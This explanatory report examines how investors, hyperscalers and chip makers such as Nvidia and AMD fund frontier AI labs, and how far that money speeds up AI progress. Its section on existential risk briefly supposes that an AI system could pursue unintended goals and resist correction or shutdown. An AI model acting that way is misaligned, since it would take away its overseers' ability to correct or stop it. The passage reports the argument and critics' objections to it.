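# Investors and chip makers in AI: their effect on the pace of development, their views on risk, and their bearing on safety commitments

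## Who pays for frontier AI and what investors disagree about

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Training and running these models takes billions of dollars' worth of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Google DeepMind can draw on the profits of its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors, including chip makers and cloud companies that also supply them.

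This dependence matters for AI safety because more money may speed up development. Several labs have also publicly promised to test, restrict, delay or stop a model under stated conditions, and keeping these safety commitments can cost shareholders money. Investors disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Where the money comes from

Venture capital firms pool money from institutions and invest it in young private companies in exchange for shares. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI companies received 61% of the venture capital invested worldwide in 2025 ($258.7 billion of $427.1 billion), up from 30% in 2022. Their share rose partly because investment in other companies fell. In dollars, AI investment in 2025 only matched that of 2021, when the whole market exceeded $800 billion.

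The dollar amounts also jumped in 2026. The data firm CB Insights counted $698.3 billion of venture investment from January to September, including $495.5 billion in AI, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. OpenAI ($132 billion) and Anthropic ($95 billion) together took nearly half of the AI total. Other firms' counts of total venture investment for the same nine months range from Crunchbase's $679 billion, cited in National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), to KPMG's $728.3 billion, cited in newmoney's *KPMG* (2026). Even in the third quarter, the slowest of the three, AI companies took $102 billion of $159 billion, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which also draws on Crunchbase.

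"Venture investment" in the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count for the United States, includes any outside purchase of shares in a startup, whether the buyer is a venture firm, a chip maker or a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns). American startups took in $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, 86% of it in AI, while American venture funds raised only $72.4 billion. Some gap is possible in any half-year because funds spend the money they raise over several years, but there is also a gap over a longer period. From 2022 to 2025, the funds raised about $524 billion and startups took in about $937 billion. Corporations, asset managers, hedge funds, sovereign funds and foreign venture firms probably supplied much of the difference.

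It is harder to establish how much each group paid, because PitchBook and NVCA give only the full size of the deals that a group joined. Deals with at least one corporate investor totaled $330.1 billion in the half-year, although they made up only about a fifth of all deals. Corporate investors include chip companies. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, owns stakes in some of its customers, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, led a €1.7 billion round for the French lab Mistral in 2025.

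The largest sums come from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build data centres and often own shares in labs. They mostly spend on their own account rather than through funding rounds. The technology analyst Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026, with $720–740 billion expected for the full year. Not all of this is for AI; Amazon's figure, for instance, includes its retail business. Venture funds worldwide had raised $157.9 billion by the end of September, according to a KPMG figure in 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). That is less than a third of what the four companies spent, and even the broad count of AI venture investment, $495.5 billion, is lower than their spending. Adding AI venture investment to the companies' capital spending would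 count some money twice, since labs spend much of what they raise on compute from hyperscalers.

Hyperscalers used to cover this spending comfortably from their own profits, but that is changing. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell 70% in a year, to $62.4 billion over the latest twelve months. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Lenders are filling part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Meta has announced plans to issue a further $95 billion of securities with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

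Public shareholders are the remaining source of funding, and they can object. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, cutting its market value by $500 billion, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, notes that weak growth in search advertising also worried investors, so AI spending was not the only cause of the fall. The companies have not cut back so far. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry adopts serious "pacing", meaning a deliberate slowing of progress so that safety work can catch up.

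The labs are now turning directly to public shareholders. SpaceX, which had bought the lab xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026 in the largest stock listing in history. OpenAI and Anthropic have also filed to go public.

### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises each fund from limited partners, which are institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. They commit money for about ten years, and the firm draws on it as it finds companies to back. The firm commonly receives 2% of the fund each year as a fee and 20% of the profit. If a $1 billion fund eventually returns $3 billion, the firm keeps $400 million of the $2 billion profit, and the limited partners receive $2.6 billion. The firm also collects about $20 million a year in fees whatever the results, so its managers earn more from a larger fund even if it performs no better.

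Most of the profit comes from very few companies, a pattern investors call the power law. Suppose the same fund has $800 million left after fees and puts $20 million into each of forty companies. Twenty fail, nineteen return the money, and one returns a hundred times the stake, or $2 billion. The other thirty-nine bring in $380 million between them, less than half of what the limited partners committed.

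A fund in this position can lose no more than its stake in any one company, while missing the winner may ruin its results. It therefore has good reason to back risky companies and press them to grow fast. Harm that a company does to outsiders affects the fund's returns only if lawsuits, regulation or lost customers lower the share price. A limited partner such as a pension fund has somewhat different incentives, because it invests across the whole economy and would lose money from a disaster anywhere in it, but it does not choose the individual deals.

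A fund's limited life also adds pressure. Investors get cash only when a company lists its shares or a buyer acquires it, and such exits have been scarce. PitchBook and NVCA expect the listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to create more value than all exits by American venture-backed companies since 2000, but many funds have no stake in any of the three.

Investors usually negotiate for more than a share of the company. They may get a board seat, or a veto over decisions such as a sale. Their shares are typically preferred stock, which lets them either take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything or convert to ordinary shares. An investor who paid $100 million for a tenth of a company would take back the $100 million if the company sold for $200 million, but would convert and receive $500 million if it sold for $5 billion.

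Investors also often pay for large rounds in instalments, and later payments can depend on conditions such as a revenue target or a change in the company's legal form. An investor who has yet to pay in full has influence that does not depend on votes. This matters particularly for OpenAI, whose investors' terms were a factor in its change from a nonprofit to a company. Outsiders often cannot see these terms. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan writes in the PitchBook and NVCA report that undisclosed terms remain unusually common outside the most sought-after companies and often come with protection for investors against losses.

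Headline figures need careful reading for the same reason. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 included $15 billion that investors had promised earlier. The round valued the whole company at $965 billion, based on the highest price in the deal, but some investors may have paid less.

### Rounds that outgrew the funds

That round raised almost as much as all American venture funds combined raised in the first half of the year. Most AI deals are far smaller. The OECD found that the average AI deal grew from $11.2 million in 2014 to $35.8 million in 2025, but the median deal in 2025 was only $5 million, and five deals made up about a quarter of all the money.

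Venture firms that wanted a meaningful share of a frontier lab had to find more capital. Newcomer's *AI Mania Pushes the VC Megafund Model to Its Limits* describes how Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and ICONIQ did so for Anthropic. They raised new funds and urged their limited partners to co-invest, which means putting in more money alongside the fund. Some also sold stakes in special purpose vehicles, companies set up to hold a single investment. Chambless compares this kind of investing to infrastructure finance, which also involves very large cheques and long waits.

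Venture capital has become concentrated in a few firms as a result. In the first half of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion, Founders Fund $10.6 billion and Thrive Capital $10 billion. Together, that was 48% of all the money American venture funds raised. Smaller investors are still active. Sound Ventures, for example, put $35 million into an early Anthropic round that the best-known firms had declined, and stands to make a very large profit.

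Newcomer doubts that the largest funds can keep growing. They depend on a fairly small pool of large institutions, many of which have big gains on paper but have received little cash. A weak Anthropic listing would make the next funds harder to raise. A firm that has built a fund around one or two labs also has a stronger motive to resist model delays and restrictive laws than a firm with forty small investments, because it has more to lose from them.

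### The existential-risk argument and three responses to it

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The best-known arguments for taking this risk seriously come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Labs are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including AI research itself. Developers train such a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than by writing its goals directly, so it may learn to behave well in training while pursuing something they did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. If it were also better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, they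 might fail to stop it, and they would not be able to try again.

Some critics doubt that trained models have goals stable enough to produce this behaviour. Others expect capabilities to grow gradually, so that developers meet small failures first and learn from them. Investment matters because it speeds up progress, leaving less time for testing, safety research and legislation before the most capable systems arrive.

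Some investors, most prominently Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen, think the risk is not real. If they are right, slowing AI development gives up medical and economic gains without improving safety.

Others accept that the risk is real but judge it smaller than the harm from delay, or from losing to China. Delay would do harm even if every country slowed down together, because people would keep dying of diseases that faster AI development might have helped cure. The argument about China applies to a one-sided slowdown, which could give the lead to developers who are no more careful. It would be much weaker if the United States and China could verify an agreement to slow down.

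A third group thinks the risk is real and should slow development. Their strongest answer to concerns about delay is that waiting only postpones AI's benefits, whereas extinction would eliminate them. They have no equally simple answer to concerns about China, so proposals to slow down often come with conditions. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed to one and someone could enforce the agreement (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). Two investors who put the same probability on catastrophe could still disagree about that proposal if only one of them expected rivals to comply.

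## How far money speeds up AI progress

AI labs use money to buy compute and hire researchers. The compute allows larger training runs and more experiments, which lead to better models. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Extra funding has reliably bought extra compute, but extra compute has raised capability unevenly, and sometimes only after years.

### From funding to compute

In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, broke down the spending of three AI companies. Compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. For part of the same year, it made up 62% of expenses at Z.ai and 57% at MiniMax, two Chinese labs. The Chinese figures come from the companies' share-listing documents. Anthropic's figure is less certain because it rests on press reports of the company's projections.

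These accounts also give a rough idea of how much the labs depended on investors. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025 and earned $4.5 billion, so investors had to cover a little over half of its expenses. The share was about 83% at MiniMax and 91% at Z.ai. All three figures somewhat overstate the need for cash, since the expenses include staff pay in shares.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Both companies' revenue has also risen quickly, so customers now pay for more of this spending.

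At OpenAI, at least, computing hardware has grown fairly closely in line with spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the electrical power of the compute OpenAI used as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at around three times its 2025 budget.

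### From compute to capability

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for most of the difference.

AI labs spend money on experiments as well as on large training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Epoch had earlier estimated that OpenAI, too, used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research. Researchers try out many ideas on smaller models before they commit to a large run, so a lab with more compute can test more of them.

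The best-known evidence that compute improves models comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it was not trained on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss fell by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase in training compute. With the same chips and methods, each further improvement of that size therefore costs ten times as much as the one before.

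Lower loss matters only if it makes models more useful. Epoch AI tracks this more broadly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models of the older kind had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI links the faster pace to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Training compute had long been growing about fivefold a year, so a change in method probably explains more of the speed-up than a change in funding. But reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute, and a poorer lab could not have done as much of it.

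Pretraining loss has followed spending even less closely. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the loss of OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

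OpenAI's compute roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, yet its loss barely changed. One reason is that much of the progress came from outside pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 almost entirely to reasoning and to training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in the same article.

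The sudden improvement in 2026 also has several possible explanations. OpenAI credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent the automation of research. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. If either OpenAI or gw is right, some of the money spent in 2024 and 2025 improved pretraining only in 2026. The amount raised in one year is therefore a poor guide to progress in the next.

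### What would happen if spending stopped growing

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much growth in spending contributes. "Effective compute" counts better methods as if they were extra chips: if a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, effective compute has doubled. Its yearly growth is the product of three factors:

growth in spending × growth in chip performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

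According to Epoch's current figures, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth Epoch measured directly.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running AI models to reach a given score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year. After limiting the data to open models, to remove the effect of changing competition between sellers, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it found an improvement of about threefold a year. This estimate is based on the cost of running models, so applying it to training is an approximation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two similar figures: an Epoch estimate for training that works out at 2.8-fold,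 and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The table uses the threefold figure. The numbers in brackets are base-10 logarithms, in which 1 stands for a tenfold increase.

| Growth per year | Spending rises as now | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5× (0.54) | 1× (0) |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× (0.17) | 1.49× (0.17) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× (0.48) | 3× (0.48) |
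| Effective compute | 15.6× (1.19) | 4.5× (0.65) |

After two years, effective compute would be about 245 times its starting level with rising spending and 20 times with flat spending. These multiples overstate the difference in progress if each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same gain in capability, as the results on loss suggest. On a logarithmic scale, progress with flat spending would run at 54% of its current pace, so what now takes a year would take 22 months. Using 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency changes the 54% to 53%, and using 4 changes it to 59%.

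So growth in spending would account for a little under half of current progress. But the calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that algorithmic progress does not depend on compute. Researchers need compute to find and test better methods. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also reports, from experiments on algorithms introduced between 2012 and 2023, that some methods help more at larger scale. A lab with a fixed budget would therefore discover less and gain less from its discoveries.

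In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the opposite assumption, that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. They derive that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, 1.49-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold. On a log scale that is 24% of the current pace, so what is now a year's progress would take about four years.

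The true figure could well be between 24% and 54%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an intermediate assumption in an economic model, that a lab that halves its research compute still does research at 71% of its former pace. Gan chose this figure for the model rather than measuring it, but it reflects the point that labs with less compute would drop their least promising experiments first.

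Progress could also hold up better than either calculation implies, because AI systems now do part of the research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

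If that is right, a lab could improve its methods faster without a matching rise in its budget. The structure of Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes the extreme case, in which AI systems keep accelerating their own improvement without more hardware.

METR's result is uncertain, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The AI systems that assist researchers also need compute to run, so this route to progress still depends on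 investors' money.

If spending stayed flat, a lab that rents its chips would gain compute only as fast as performance per dollar improves. A company that buys the same value of chips every year keeps the old ones, so its total compute would grow faster than the table implies for some years.

### What money cannot buy quickly

The calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn money into compute. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws enough power for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front. A company that raised the money for a new site today could expect to start using it around the beginning of 2029. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have more than twice that by January 2028,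 because of spending decisions Meta has already made.

Chip production is a tighter limit. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Since a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, this implies that total spending on chips is growing only about 1.7-fold a year. Memory has become a larger part of the problem, making up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by Epoch's count in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Part of the rise may be due to newer chips carrying more memory, but where supply is short, extra money raises prices before it raises output.

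Anthropic's compute spending can grow fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold, because they are taking a larger share of the total. Frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, so a lab with enough money can rent capacity that would otherwise go to someone else. Anthropic and Google, for example, both rent compute from SpaceX. Renting can speed up one lab within months, but it doesn't add to the world's supply of chips. The effect on overall progress depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. Frontier development gains if they had been running a shopping site's recommendations, but if they come from a rival lab, much of one lab's gain is the other's loss.

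This source of growth will eventually run out. Epoch AI thinks the leading labs may hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. Speeding up production would be very expensive, as the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

For now, an additional dollar of funding probably speeds up AI progress less than the average dollar did in the past. Epoch studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Withdrawing money would affect progress sooner than adding it would. A lab that could no longer pay its cloud bills would have to cut back within months, although other buyers might take over its chips. Over several years, both adding and withdrawing money matter more, because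 chip makers and builders expand only if they expect someone to pay.

There is less agreement about how soon physical limits will affect the models themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, think it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030, but also that progress will continue at its recent pace or accelerate. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. One well-funded lab can avoid a shortage for a year by outbidding others, so METR's finding is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

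### Venture capital and innovation in general

Economists have long had trouble establishing that venture capital causes innovation, because investors look for industries with promising technology, and such industries would produce more inventions even without them. In *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000), Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner tried to separate the effect of the money from that of the technology. They compared venture funding, corporate research spending and patents across twenty American manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. Part of their analysis used a 1979 policy change, in which the US Department of Labor clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital, and much more money flowed in. The clarification was unrelated to new technology in any particular industry, so a later rise in patents in the industries that received the most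 venture money is more likely to be an effect of the money.

Venture capital equalled less than 3% of corporate research spending between 1983 and 1992, but Kortum and Lerner estimate that it accounted for about 8% of industrial innovation. By that estimate, a dollar of venture capital produced roughly three times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research. They also checked whether venture-backed companies simply patented more of what they invented. In a sample of companies from one Massachusetts county, other inventors cited the venture-backed companies' patents more often than those of other companies, which suggests that they were at least as valuable.

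Applying the threefold figure to frontier AI would be a mistake. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and the policy change coincided with other changes in the American economy. More importantly, venture capital was scarce then. Investors chose a few small companies and supervised them closely, which may explain much of the effect. By contrast, an investor who joins a $65 billion round for a famous lab mostly pays for compute. The study supports the claim that outside money can speed up innovation, but it is little help in predicting how much another $10 billion would speed up AI progress.

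In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf studied a situation more like the present one, in which investors have a great deal of money. They followed American startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in "hot" periods, when investors were backing many companies, were less likely to go public, but those that did had higher valuations on the day they listed, and more patents with more citations. This held even for the most experienced investors. Because exciting technology could itself create a hot market, they also examined changes in the supply of money using earlier fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Institutions tend to decide on buyout and venture funds together, for reasons that have little to do with startups. These results pointed in the same direction.

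Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that plentiful money lets investors take chances on stranger ideas, because a promising startup can more easily find funding for its next stage. Booms therefore produce both more failures and more important inventions. The study's comparison of patents covers only companies that survived long enough to go public, and the late-1990s boom weighs heavily in the period studied. In AI, the finding applies best to new labs with unusual approaches, and less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which use investors' money largely to scale up methods that already work.

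### DeepSeek and the need for outside capital

The Chinese lab DeepSeek came close to the frontier without any venture investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which R1 was based, put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, calculated from 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

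The figure leaves out staff, earlier research and experiments, as the technical report states, although many commentators took it as proof that a frontier model costs very little. DeepSeek also did not have to start by buying chips, because High-Flyer had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. If DeepSeek resembled the labs in Epoch's studies, the final run was only a minority of its spending on research compute. DeepSeek did without outside investors because it had a wealthy owner.

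It also had the advantage of following others. According to the figures in the table, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls about 4.5-fold a year, so a lab that reaches the leader's level a year later would pay less than a quarter as much. A follower may also save on experiments because it already knows which approaches worked. Epoch looked for this saving at MiniMax and Z.ai by comparing the compute used in their final training runs with their total research compute. The comparison suggested a saving at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the evidence is inconclusive.

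Liang said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on exports of advanced chips. This seemed to have changed by October 2026, when press reports said DeepSeek was close to raising about $12 billion from outside investors. The round would not prove that High-Flyer could no longer fund DeepSeek, since a company may raise money for other reasons, such as giving its employees' shares a market price. But the amount is far more than DeepSeek appears to have needed for V3, though it is modest by the standards of the leading labs, as Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than four months.

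DeepSeek's history suggests that a lab can catch up with the frontier on one rich backer's money, at least if it starts with enough chips. Staying there is harder, because the leaders' compute budgets triple or quadruple every year. Google DeepMind can rely on Alphabet to fund that growth, but an independent lab would need either very fast-growing revenue or outside investors.

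## Nvidia: a chip maker that finances its customers

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, at about four times what they cost to make. For the quarter ending 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a profit of $65.3 billion. It uses part of its profits to buy shares in AI labs and cloud companies, and it guarantees some of their rent. Those companies then spend money on Nvidia's chips, which is why critics call the arrangement circular financing.

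Labs often rent their chips from a hyperscaler or a "neocloud", a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips. So Nvidia can support a lab's demand for chips by financing the lab, its cloud supplier or the developer that owns the data centre.

### How Nvidia's money comes back as chip orders

Nvidia finances AI labs most directly by buying new shares in them. The lab spends the money on compute, and its cloud supplier orders chips from Nvidia. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 as part of a $110 billion round, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares* (2026). A plan announced in September 2025 had linked investment more tightly to orders. Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed each of ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

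When Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips. Anthropic had until then relied mainly on chips from Google and Amazon. Nvidia (2025) announced in its results that month that Anthropic would adopt Nvidia's systems for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of computing capacity.

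Nvidia also promises to buy shares later. In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed $25 billion of such commitments, $18 billion of them due by January 2027. The commitments depend on conditions that Nvidia does not specify. A lab that holds such a promise can plan its compute contracts before it receives the money.

With a guarantee, Nvidia pays nothing unless the customer defaults. A developer typically borrows much of the cost of a data centre and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. If the tenant is a lab that loses money, lenders charge more or refuse, because the lab may not survive a twenty-year lease. If Nvidia guarantees part of the rent, lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit as well. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that such a guarantee would let the developer of a site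 for OpenAI borrow more cheaply.

Nvidia promises some neoclouds that it will rent any capacity they cannot sell. The neocloud buys Nvidia's chips and can rent them to anyone who pays more. The promise typically lasts six years and guarantees the neocloud a minimum income, which it can show its lenders. In return, Nvidia may get a share of the revenue. These promises came to $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

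### One deal in numbers

Suppose a lab wants a $40 billion data centre, with $24 billion going to Nvidia's equipment and $16 billion to land, buildings, power and everything else. Nvidia buys $10 billion of the lab's shares, and other investors and lenders supply the remaining $30 billion.

Nvidia pays out $10 billion and receives $24 billion in orders. The equipment costs it $6 billion to make, so it gains $8 billion in cash and also holds the shares. At most $10 billion of the $24 billion is Nvidia's own cash returning. If the lab spends every investor's money in the same proportions, the returning amount is $6 billion, because Nvidia supplied a quarter of the investors' money. Nvidia would report the full $24 billion as revenue and record the shares separately.

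How much of this demand is new depends on what the lab would have done without Nvidia's money:

| Without Nvidia's $10 billion, the lab would have | New orders due to the deal | Nvidia's gross profit on them |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the money elsewhere | $0 | $0 |
| Built a data centre three-quarters the size | $6 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Built nothing, because other investors would have stayed away | $24 billion | $18 billion |

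In the middle case, Nvidia breaks even if its shares in the lab turn out to be worth $5.5 billion, because it has already made $4.5 billion on the chips. A venture fund would need the shares to be worth $10 billion. A chip maker can therefore afford to pay more for a lab's shares than a purely financial investor. But this holds only if Nvidia had chips to spare. If other buyers were waiting for the same chips, the lab's orders would displace theirs and Nvidia would earn nothing extra.

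Now suppose that Nvidia guarantees the rent on the building instead of buying shares. The developer borrows $16 billion, and the guarantee leads lenders to charge 6% a year rather than 9%. Its annual interest falls from $1.44 billion to $0.96 billion, so it can charge a lower rent. Nvidia has spent no cash, so none comes back as orders, but it would bear part of the loss if the lab failed.

### How large the commitments are

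Nvidia's equity investments stood at $99 billion on 26 July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Some of these holdings have little to do with financing customers. The largest publicly traded one, according to The Next Web, was $30 billion of shares in the chip maker Intel, for which Nvidia had paid $5 billion. SpaceX, whose lab xAI is a large buyer of Nvidia chips, came next at $21 billion. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, which is a closer measure of how much it finances its customers.

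The total kept rising, to $109.7 billion on 25 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). The comparable July figure is $93.9 billion. The $99 billion also includes about $5 billion of shares under long-term restrictions on sale, which appear elsewhere in the accounts. Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of stock in AI companies in the first nine months of its financial year, up from $4.95 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026). It spent nearly as much on other companies' shares as on buying back its own.

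Nvidia's largest single commitment is a guarantee for OpenAI, which it signed in August. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing. In July the press had reported that Nvidia was considering one of $250 billion. The signed guarantee covers leases held by an OpenAI affiliate on a campus that SB Energy, a developer in the SoftBank group, is building in Pike County, Ohio. The campus's nine buildings are to hold about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice the power of all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

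Each building's guarantee generally starts when the building is ready for use, and the first starts in the fiscal year that begins in January 2028. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks over the 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantee covers defined parts of the rent and power bills, and it ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site will house only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia may also choose to back a further 3.8 gigawatts there.

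*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) traces what would happen if the tenant stopped paying. The tenant would first have some time to pay, after which Nvidia could choose to pay in its place. Nvidia would owe its main payment only after a qualifying default and a period for checking the claim. In Perera's reading, landlords, buyers of the buildings and their lenders would bear losses before Nvidia did. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, though this would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

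Nvidia's maximum exposure, including smaller guarantees, was $118 billion in October. It had not yet made any payments on the guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026), but this is not very reassuring because most of them had not taken effect yet.

### AMD's warrants and Google's two roles

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips for AI, won OpenAI's business by offering it AMD shares. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD chips. In return AMD gave it warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI can use the warrants in stages as its purchases grow and AMD's share price passes certain targets, the last of which is $600. At $200 a share, roughly the price after the announcement, all the warrants together would have been worth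 $32 billion, or more than $5 billion per gigawatt.

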